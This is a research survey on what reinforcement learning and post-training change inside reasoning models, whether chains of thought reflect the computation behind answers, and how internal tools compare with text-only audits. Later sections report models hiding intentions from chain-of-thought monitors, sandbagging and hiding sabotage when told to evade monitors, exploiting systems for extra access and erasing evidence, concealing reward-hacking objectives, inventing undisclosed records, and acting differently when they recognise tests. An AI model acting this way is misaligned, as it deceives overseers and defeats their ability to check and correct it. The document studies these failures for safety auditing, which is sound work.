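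### Playing better without new concepts

Formatting explains much less in the Tic-Tac-Toe experiments of *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*. Even when forced to answer in the required format, the original models chose a best move in only 0.4% to 8.0% of positions, compared with 27% to 76% after RL. Some of this improvement must come from learning to give legal moves. But the best RL model also learned something about which moves are good, because in positions with at least five legal moves it chose a best move 64% of the time, compared with 39% for a player who picks a legal move at random.

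Probes nevertheless found no new information in the model after RL. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed scored 1 both before and after RL. The scores for harder ideas, such as whether a player must block, started between 0.68 and 0.87 and changed by at most 0.005. RL did change how prominent the information was. In the middle layers, the stage of the game became a much stronger influence on the overall arrangement of the activations.

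These probe results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the models improved without strategic reasoning. A model could learn a new way to turn known facts about the board into a move without storing any new concept that a probe could read. The researchers' patching experiment makes this plausible because it shows that the choice of move forms late. They took pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the activations for the first board into the run on the second. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model's choice to the first board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, but at layers 13, 17 and 21 it had no effect.

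They also measured activations only at the last token of the prompt, in eleven layers. If the model learned to work something out while writing its reasoning, these measurements would have missed it.

### Before and after the chain of thought

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, studied what happens inside models as they write. They trained probes to read the correct answer to a true-or-false or multiple-choice question from a model's last layer, and called the probe's accuracy "representation quality". They compared seven models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, including base and instruction-tuned models, two distilled reasoning models and one trained purely by RL.

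Before the models wrote anything, post-training made little difference. These are the largest improvements over the base model that any of the others achieved, in percentage points:

| Task | Answer read from activations before writing | Answer the model gave after writing |
|---|---|---|
| Hard logic puzzles, true or false | 2.05 | 30.05 |
| Mathematics, true or false | 10.75 | 49.05 |

The probe became more accurate as the models wrote, at least on the harder reasoning tasks, and its final accuracy was higher for the strong reasoning models. On a simpler deduction task, where it was almost perfect at the start, it tended to get worse.

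To find out what drives the improvement, the researchers gave the instruction-tuned model reasoning written by other models. The quality of its representations depended more on which model wrote the reasoning than on its own weights. Rows of dots, repeated questions and reasoning about unrelated problems didn't help, so extra computation alone wasn't enough. Even the original base model's representations improved when it read reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

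This fits the idea that post-training mostly changes what a model writes, and that the text then changes the model's internal state. But it doesn't show that the base model could have produced the reasoning, because following a proof is easier than finding one. A probe may also succeed because the text has already stated the answer or ruled out the alternatives. The probing method could also learn part of some tasks by itself. On an easier multiple-choice deduction task, it reached 57% accuracy on a randomly initialised model, compared with 25% for guessing. Only one of the seven models was trained purely by RL, and the distilled ones did better, so the results are stronger evidence about post-training in general than about RL.

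### Do reasoning models use more of their layers?

Hu and colleagues infer from two findings that RL improves reasoning through longer text rather than through deeper computation for each token. Nepal and colleagues (2025) found that the layers most important for mathematics are largely fixed after pretraining and stay the same through post-training. Another study found that reasoning models closely match their base models in effective depth, which is roughly how many layers contribute usefully to an answer.

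Both findings are compatible with changes within the layers, because a layer can be equally important before and after RL and still pass on different information. Other work in the same survey trained small steering vectors to imitate RL and found that the gains were spread over the whole network.

### Larger models and longer runs

Results from models with about a billion parameters are most useful as a warning that a large gain in a benchmark score can come mainly from the answer format. Studies of larger models also have to rule this out. The small-model results can't set an upper limit on what RL does. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, formatting came first, with 86% of the strengthening of features complete within 50 steps, and reasoning improved later, so a short run would miss most of the improvement in reasoning. Similar formatting features also grew stronger in models with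 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the ablation tests there were inconclusive.

Wen and colleagues point out that cost has kept most research on RL for reasoning to models of at most 32 billion parameters. Heavier post-training may also change a model's internals more. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) found that light GRPO training didn't change a measure of how activations are arranged, whereas Google's full post-training of Gemma 2 2B did. But Google's training also included SFT and distillation, and the test gave a chat model plain text without its usual markers, so the paper doesn't attribute the difference to the amount of training.

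The hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues include the largest RL-trained model among the internal comparisons, with 32 billion parameters. On harder problems, steering closed only part of the gap. The rest could reflect reasoning that RL created, or reasoning that the base model already had but the steering vectors failed to bring out.

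## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Post-training changes what a model writes before it answers, and that text then changes the model's internal state. This raises two separate questions. Do the written steps affect the answer, and do they describe the computation that produced it? Addition is a good test case because the school method has a known intermediate value, the carry. If a column has digits aᵢ and bᵢ and an incoming carry cᵢ, the method computes:

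rᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ

answer digit = rᵢ mod 10

cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊rᵢ / 10⌋

Here, "mod 10" keeps the last digit and the brackets mean rounding down. In 36 + 59, the units column gives 6 + 9 = 15, so the answer digit is 5 and the carry is 1. The tens column gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95.

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it does this, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one internal path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit exactly. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations,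 but had to develop its own way of calculating.

That explanation described the computation poorly, and it came too late to affect the answer. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering, the 1 would have become part of its input, and the model could have used it to work out the tens digit. The written step would then have affected the answer, even if the model had found the 15 by some other method.

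### Reading and changing a carry

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The first had been through SFT, the second had also had a form of preference training called direct preference optimization (DPO), and the last had also had RLVR. The problems had two, four or six digits. Dalton trained probes to read the carry into each column from the first and last of these checkpoints, with these average accuracies:

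| Where the probe reads the carry | Always guessing the commoner value | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Two-thirds of the way through the chain of thought | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Digits of the answer | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |

RLVR made little difference to how well probes could read the carries, but it is less clear that either checkpoint had computed them. With random digits, a probe that knew only one of the two digits in a column could predict the carry out of it 75% of the time, since a 9 nearly always produces a carry and a 1 hardly ever does. Dalton's probes did no better than that, though the comparison is rough because the problems weren't purely random. Dalton calls the fall in the probes' accuracy during the chain small, but it brings them close to guessing.

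Dalton then tried to change the carry. In 36 + 59, changing the carry into the tens column from 1 to 0 should turn 95 into 85. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along unrelated directions. A second method learned which part of an activation to swap between two problems to swap their carries. It produced the predicted answer for 1.6% of 64 new pairs after SFT and 12.5% after RLVR. Ordinary activation patching never produced the predicted answer.

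These failures could mean that Olmo has no single carry variable, as seems to be true of Claude 3.5 Haiku, or that the carry is spread over more tokens or layers than Dalton changed. They therefore don't show which method Olmo uses.

### Exchanging chains of thought between models

Dalton separated writing a chain of thought from using it by giving each checkpoint chains written by the others, as if it had written them itself, and then asking for the answer. On 77 problems with four or six digits, the three checkpoints had similar accuracy when given the same chain, and all three did best with chains from the RLVR checkpoint. Later training seems to have changed what the model wrote more than how it used the chain.

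A second exchange, on 100 problems with two or four digits, helps to explain the advantage:

| Checkpoint that answers | No chain | Chain from SFT checkpoint | Chain from RLVR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| RLVR | 98% | 91% | 95% |

The SFT chains had ended in the right answer on 90 of these problems and the RLVR chains on 97, so the receivers may simply have reused the answer. Dalton can't tell whether they copied it, checked it or calculated it from the steps. The RLVR chains were better than the SFT chains, but both checkpoints did better still when they answered immediately, without a chain.

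On ten problems that both checkpoints could solve without a chain, the SFT chain reached a wrong answer. When given that chain, the SFT checkpoint repeated the chain's wrong answer on all ten problems and the RLVR checkpoint on seven. This is clear evidence that written steps can affect the answer.

On the full set of problems, writing out steps raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points after RLVR. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points after SFT and fell by 2.6 after DPO, but neither change was statistically significant. When Dalton compared SFT and RLVR on the same 290 problems, the gain was 2.4 points for SFT and 6.2 for RLVR. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −2.1 to 9.7 points, so RLVR may not have increased the benefit of writing out steps. All these comparisons exclude unfinished responses, and this exclusion removed about half of the six-digit problems for the RLVR checkpoint.

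A chain of thought also changes the features active inside a model. Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a small set of sparse-autoencoder features from runs with a chain into runs without one. This raised the probability of the answer in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million.

### Blocking attention to a step

To find out which steps matter, Dalton used a method from Bogdan and colleagues (2025). The researcher keeps the text of the chain fixed, stops all later tokens from attending to one step, and measures how far the model's predictions change:

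importance of step i = max(largest change in any later step, change in the answer)

The changes are KL divergences averaged over tokens. Steps that applied a carry mattered more after DPO and RLVR than after SFT, while formatting and repetitions of the question mattered little at any checkpoint. DPO made the carry steps more important without improving accuracy, so a model can depend on a step and still use it badly.

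Part of the increase may be unrelated to carries. Blocking any step changed the predictions for the next one by an average of 0.75 after SFT and 1.42 after RLVR, which suggests later training made the model more sensitive to its text in general. Subtraction scores were also higher overall after DPO and RLVR, but the difference was less specific to borrowing steps.

Dalton also let the models continue writing with the block in place. Blocking the step that applied a carry did little more harm than blocking a random step, probably because the step before it often stated the same carry. Blocking both steps did much more harm:

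| Checkpoint | Accuracy with nothing blocked | Two random steps blocked | Both carry steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| RLVR | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

This is good evidence that the models used the written carries, though blocking them also changed other digits and stopped some responses from finishing. It is weak evidence that RLVR made the model depend on them more. When counting changes to the digit in the relevant column, Dalton found a clear effect only for RLVR, but overall accuracy fell 32 points below the random control after SFT and 25 points below it after RLVR. The percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so they probably come from 28 problems rather than the 51 the paper lists.

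All these results come from one family of models with 7 billion parameters. Dalton used the Instruct variant because the Think variant, which is trained to reason at length, wrote too much to be practical. The two variants may use their text differently. The checkpoints differ in training data as well as method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR.

### Three tests for a whole chain

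Blocking works best when the researcher knows which steps a problem requires. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose three tests that don't need this knowledge. Each compares p, the probability of the model's answer after its own chain, with q, the probability of the same answer after a change:

score = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

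- Necessity removes the chain.
- Substantivity replaces it with reasoning about an unrelated problem.
- Paraphrasability rewords it, and reverses the sign of the score.

A necessity score near 0 suggests that the model wrote its reasoning to justify an answer it already had. A substantivity score near 0 suggests that the model used the extra computing time but not the content of the reasoning. A strongly negative paraphrasability score suggests that the exact wording carries hidden information.

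The researchers trained versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think to have each of these faults, for example by giving one version the answer in the prompt. They report that the tests could tell the faults apart. However, the scores can mislead, because a chain that raises the probability of an answer by less can score higher. A chain that raises it from 10% to 90% has a necessity of 0.91, while one that raises it from 90% to 99.9% has a necessity of 0.98.

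A chain can also pass all three tests and still misdescribe the computation. For example, a written carry may be necessary, specific to the problem and easy to reword, even if the model didn't find it by adding the digits in the column.

### Steps written after the answer is settled

Some written steps seem to come after the model has settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises the model's confidence in its answer the most. If confidence is 0.20 before the first sentence, then 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after each of the next four, the boundary is the third sentence.

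They tested three models with 14 to 26 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and science questions, using only chains that had improved the answer. On average, the boundary was nearer the middle of the chain than the end. Gemma 4 usually reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Later sentences often expressed doubt or rechecked the work, but the answer stayed the same.

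The researchers also changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the rest of the chain, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary. Changing half the numbers lowered these figures to 27% and 72%. Scalena and colleagues describe the later steps as having little or no influence, which is too strong if changing half their numbers can change more than a quarter of answers. Even a genuine check will leave the answer unchanged when it confirms that the answer is right.

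For addition, by contrast, at most 18.8% of cases in Dalton's experiments had settled on the right answer halfway through the chain, whichever checkpoints wrote and read it. Accuracy was often high before the chain began, fell during it and recovered near the end. The model may still have had the answer when accuracy fell, because forcing an early answer can make a model look less decided than it is. For example, cutting off a calculation after the tens column could prompt the model to give a partial result.

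*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B: forced answers, a probe on the model's activations, and a second language model that reads the chain so far. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the second model could tell what the answer would be. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together.

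Scalena and colleagues measured the gap between how fast a probe of the model's activations improved and how fast a reader of its written reasoning did, with 0 meaning the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so the text lagged behind the activations even on the harder questions. They found that model family matters more than task difficulty.

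Models can also choose an action before they write anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict from a model's activations, before it wrote its first reasoning token, whether it would use an external tool. Steering the activations along the direction that predicted the decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which researchers steered models towards wrong answers. Some of the resulting chains of thought contained made-up, false premises, and others reached conclusions that didn't follow. Steering is artificial, but these experiments show that a model can write plausible reasoning for a decision that the reasoning didn't produce.

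Models don't always decide on an answer early in their written reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision scored no better than a text-only baseline for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, at 0.64 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They reached 0.976 only at the end. The paper also warns that a late probe may only be detecting what the reasoning has already stated, so agreement between the probe and the text doesn't show that the stated reason came before the decision.

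### Do reasoning habits predict right answers?

Reasoning models often write that they are unsure or want to check a step. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined how often such behaviours occur and whether they accompany right answers. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 language and vision-language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o to label nine behaviours. For each one they calculated:

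lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

Reasoning models corrected themselves in about 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for the other models. They also tested hypotheses and expressed uncertainty much more often. Among the language models, the lift was 12.4 percentage points for self-correction, 1.0 for hypothesis testing and −13.9 for expressing uncertainty. Expressing confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had one of the highest lifts, at 79.6 points, but reasoning training hardly increased this behavior.

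That last result is difficult to trust. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the responses, so it may have labelled confidence as justified because the response was right. Harder questions probably also cause both more doubt and more errors. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared eight Qwen3-4B responses to each of 250 mathematics problems. In the model's reasoning version, self-correction raised the chance of a right answer by 27 points, and well-matched confidence raised it by 31. Expressing uncertainty made almost no difference.

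These are still correlations, but they suggest self-correction is more useful than the overall lift implies. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe showed a large change in the expected answer. So phrases that express backtracking or realisation can reflect a real change inside the model, though many reasoning models also write them when nothing changes.

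### Do models disclose what influenced them?

A chain of thought can omit an influence on the answer. Dalton cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models may change their answer because of a hint without mentioning the hint, and Chen and colleagues (2025), who found the same in reasoning models. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a review, concludes that chains often don't match the model's real decision process. In an example from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to write the steps.

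Training can make such omissions more likely. Liu and colleagues describe research at OpenAI in which penalising undesirable thoughts taught models to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave. That research is about monitorability, or how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. One measure of monitorability multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it passes. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and passes 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72.

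OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what the chain contained. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra used a code to conceal information. In the company's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, even though it was harder to monitor.

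OpenAI bases its warning about evasion largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. The decline in monitorability seems broader, since The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding it at most response lengths. We can't attribute the decline to post-training, because the two models also differ in other ways. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped layers, but OpenAI reportedly considers them largely or entirely unrelated to the decline.

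More reinforcement learning doesn't always give a model more control over its chain of thought. Blockchain News (2026) reported on an earlier OpenAI study in which such training reduced this control more than tenfold in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. By contrast, Astra scored 60.9% for control, compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to Forkast. Both results come from press reports, and the Olmo model may be a poor guide to frontier models because it is small and was trained only on mathematics.

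### Do hard problems force useful steps into the text?

A model can't leave out a step that it must write to find the answer. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine two separately learned facts only when they wrote out the first result. The GPQA-Diamond results support this argument for larger models, since the probe couldn't read the answer until the models had done much of their reasoning in text. Scalena and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B sometimes considered one or more wrong answers with high confidence before reaching its final answer. The chains of thought where this happened were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer, and separate attempts at the same problem tended to include the same wrong answers, which would be unlikely if the early steps were only for show.

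The argument depends on what is hard for a particular model. When Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models distilled from it, they could read the answer to recall questions earlier in the larger model. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance. As models improve, they may therefore need to write fewer of the steps that a monitor relies on. Looped models can also do more of the reasoning before they write each token. OpenAI suggests that Astra's ability to evade monitoring may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, but such tasks can include harmful actions.

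Even on a hard problem, a model only has to write the steps that help it reach the answer. A model that sabotages a program might need to work through the code in its chain of thought, but it wouldn't necessarily need to write down why it introduced a particular bug.

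## What do output-only evaluations miss in practice?

Tools that examine a model's internals have revealed secrets that models never stated and signs that a model suspected it was being tested. Some of these findings are much better confirmed than others. In direct comparisons, tools that use only text have often matched or outperformed internal tools.

### Planted secrets

An audit is easiest to check when researchers planted the problem themselves. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward-hacking objective, to seek high scores in ways its developers wouldn't want, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams found the objective without knowing in advance what it was.

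That success can't all be credited to internal access. Marks and colleagues also introduced a text-only technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal things the model has learned to hide as the assistant. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), auditors who used tools such as sparse autoencoders needed the training data to find the root cause. In a later audit of the same model, an AI agent used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to find the cause without that data.

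An NLA has two parts. One turns an activation vector z into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a vector ẑ. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the training reward as:

reward = −2 (1 − cos(z, ẑ))

The reward is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and −2 if they are at right angles. It does not require the description to be true. An NLA could score well by repeating the text the model had just read, so researchers have to check that a description comes from the activation.

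"Taboo" models, which are fine-tuned to hint at a secret word but never say it, are useful for this check. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 12 of them and found that the NLA's descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The NLA might still have inferred the word from hints in the text.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues largely ruled that out. They subtracted the original model's activations from the taboo model's at the same token and had the NLA describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, where the text was only formatting and a standard instruction to be helpful. That text contained no hint of the word, so the information must have come from the activations.

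### When narrow training has broad effects

A developer can also cause a hidden change by accident. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied three such models, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. An evaluator who tested the medical-advice model only on medical questions would miss its bad behavior on other subjects.

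One possible explanation involves persona features, which track a kind of character the model can imitate. If bad medical advice strengthens a feature for a malicious character, that feature could affect answers on every subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) as a case where sparse autoencoders revealed features linked to problematic behaviour.

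A persona feature would be most valuable as an early warning. To use it as one, a developer would have to track it across checkpoints and show that it rises before ordinary evaluations detect a problem. A feature that rises only when the answers get worse could help explain the problem, but wouldn't detect it any sooner.

### A sycophantic model with two labels

Internal and output measurements can also lead to different labels for the same behaviour. Jain, Yost and Abdullah's *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. They wrote 948 situations involving social pressure and ran each with four system prompts. Three prompts described a persona that agrees to win approval, keep harmony or avoid conflict, and the fourth was neutral.

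They then asked which persona the neutral runs most resembled. For the outputs, they used a separate network that turns sentences into vectors:

| Nearest persona to the neutral run | Approval-seeking | Harmony-seeking | Conflict-avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 18 | 6.8% | 8.6% | 84.7% |
| Outputs | 54.2% | 25.0% | 20.8% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model processes social pressure in a conflict-avoiding way but expresses itself in a socially engaging one. But the neutral run may be nearest to the conflict-avoiding persona only because that persona's prompt changes the activations least. If that prompt moved them by 2 units and the other two moved them by 5 and 6, the neutral run would be nearest to the conflict-avoiding persona even if it involved no conflict avoidance.

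Other results fit this explanation. A language model judging the outputs recognised the conflict-avoiding persona only 18.7% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among five options. In the activations, the neutral runs also formed a cluster fully separate from the conflict-avoiding one.

The personas are easy to tell apart from the model's activations. A probe separated them perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while the judge identified only 57.8% of the outputs. But the probe learned from labelled examples, and the activations came from runs whose prompts contained the persona instructions. A fairer test replaced the persona prompts with situations designed to create each kind of pressure, and a probe still reached 96.7% at layer 18. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this probe may have detected patterns in the wording of the situations.

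The intervention results are mixed. Adding a persona's main directions to neutral runs recovered 98% of the behavioural shift for approval-seeking and 86% for harmony-seeking, but only 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the directions from runs that used the persona prompts had little effect. The study is fairly good evidence that similar sycophantic answers can come with different internal states. The evidence for calling the model's default state "conflict-avoiding" is much weaker, and all the results come from one model.

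### Signs that a model suspects a test

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two findings from Anthropic's audits of its own models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) revealed cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the output didn't mention this reasoning. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit that gave it more access to a system than it was supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

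The internal reading added different information in each case. Anyone with a full record of Mythos Preview's actions could have seen the exploit and the cleanup, so the NLA added only a possible motive. For Opus 4.8, the text gave no sign of a grader.

Neither case has a known correct answer, like the secret word in a taboo model. NLA descriptions often contain false claims, so researchers still have to check a description that mentions a grader. They could suppress the corresponding representation and see whether the model behaves differently. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding true ones near the end of training, but this works only for claims that a judge can check against the text.

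The researchers also tried a case where they knew the truth. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the runs in which it invented a record without disclosing this. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages used phrases such as "mock license records". This suggests the model represented the record as fake, though it may only have represented it as resembling an example. The scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

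### What a test can't establish if the model recognises it

A model that recognises tests could behave well in them and badly elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, sets out when this makes it impossible to identify a model's values from its test results. The argument has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes a finite set of interactions.
2. The model can act on cues that are correlated with being in a test.
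3. At least two possible sets of values would produce the same behaviour in every tested interaction but different behaviour elsewhere.

So no test result can be evidence for one set of values over the other, for the same reason as with the networks that no permitted experiment can tell apart.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails are present in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time after deployment. Three agents pass the test. One avoids lava everywhere, another needs the guardrails to find its way, and the third takes a dangerous shortcut whenever they are missing.

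The conclusion depends mainly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating it. Any finite test leaves some behaviour unobserved, even if the model can't recognise tests. If it can recognise them, the unobserved behaviour could differ systematically from the observed behaviour, and running more tests of the same kind won't help. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely the bad alternative is.

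Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between testing and deployment:

V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R))

V is the largest difference between tests and deployment in the probability of any kind of action. I(Z; R) measures how much the model's input reveals about whether it is in a test. It is 0 if the input reveals nothing and about 0.69 if the input always reveals whether it is a test. A value of 0.02 allows V to reach 0.2, so a behaviour that never occurs in tests could still occur in 20% of deployed interactions. To guarantee that it occurs in no more than 1%, I(Z; R) would have to be at most 0.00005. Realistic tests are therefore worth building, but this formula alone offers little reassurance unless they are extremely realistic.

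Looking inside the model doesn't automatically solve the problem, because activations recorded during a test also come from a finite set of interactions. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robustly good values.

### The case for better behavioural tests

Many evaluations use outputs badly, so their failures don't show that outputs contain too little information. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study AI agents as other sciences study behaviour, by changing the environment and observing how the agents respond. Two negotiators might win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They would score the same, but a record of their actions would show the difference.

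Cherep and colleagues cite a simple robot controller that ignored its sensors but was competitive with learned controllers on standard benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse while the simple one kept working. Researchers could discover this difference without examining either controller's internals.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment for language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program that contained a function called randomNum(max, min), and 26 of its 30 responses misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error fell to 1 in 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. A full investigation usually cost one or two dollars.

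The researchers then tested whether tools that read a model's internals could help predict the results of such experiments. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would greatly affect the model's behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The conclusion held when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead.

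The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. When a change did affect behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated a causal link only 0.6% of the time. This is good evidence that reading activations isn't enough to predict what a model will do on a different prompt. The study excluded patching and steering, which can test causes directly, because they are too close to running the experiment.

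### Who wins when auditors have both?

In AuditBench, a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They trained some on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

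With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was text-only, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second language model wrote many fragments of text, and the audited model continued them without the usual chat format. The next two best tools, also text-only, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

Internal tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. On these models, the average success rate was 46.9% with an internal tool, compared with 40.2% for chat alone and 86.6% for the text-continuation tool. When the training explicitly penalised confessions, the internal tools did slightly worse than chat alone on average. On the hardest models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

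An agent investigating a model can fail to use a clue that an internal tool finds. One model wrote programs that passed their tests by including the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for competitive programming problems, but the agents asked only generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. In another case, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. Two of the text-only tools raised the count to 15.

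Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which auditors with text-only access failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. *Pando* (2026) found that text-only questioning matched or beat every internal method when the model explained its decisions faithfully, but the research on written reasoning shows that evaluators can't rely on such explanations being faithful.

Two of the newest comparisons are more favourable to internal tools. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that their NLA detected emergent misalignment better than a text-only baseline, though it didn't match the best existing methods for comparing models. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blog author's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when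 it read the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate with the text alone. An internal tool may therefore help most when the auditor is no more capable than the model it audits.

These results may not carry over to ordinary models, because nearly all the audited models had been narrowly fine-tuned. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that such training can damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Across 19 models with planted quirks, the logit lens recovered the quirk better from models that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Damage from fine-tuning could therefore make some internal tools look worse than they are. Narrow training can also leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which would make other internal tools look better than they are.

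### What each kind of access allows

An evaluator who has only text can still do much more than run a benchmark. Changing one part of a prompt and collecting many responses can identify a cause, as it did for the misread function. Scoring format and correctness separately would show when a higher score comes mostly from using the right markers. But some of the strongest text-only methods need more than a chat window, because they require control over the start of the reply or removal of the chat format.

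Output-only evaluations are worst at detecting rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 runs, its rate of misbehaviour is probably below about 0.1%. A service handling a million similar requests a day could still have up to 1,000 failures daily. This calculation assumes that the test prompts are typical of real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

An evaluator can search a model's activations for a secret, a suspicion of being tested or a known feature without waiting for the model to mention it. The evaluator then needs to check the reading with an intervention or a new behavioural test. NLAs take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging activations over many tokens, but this can hide a signal that appears at only one of them.

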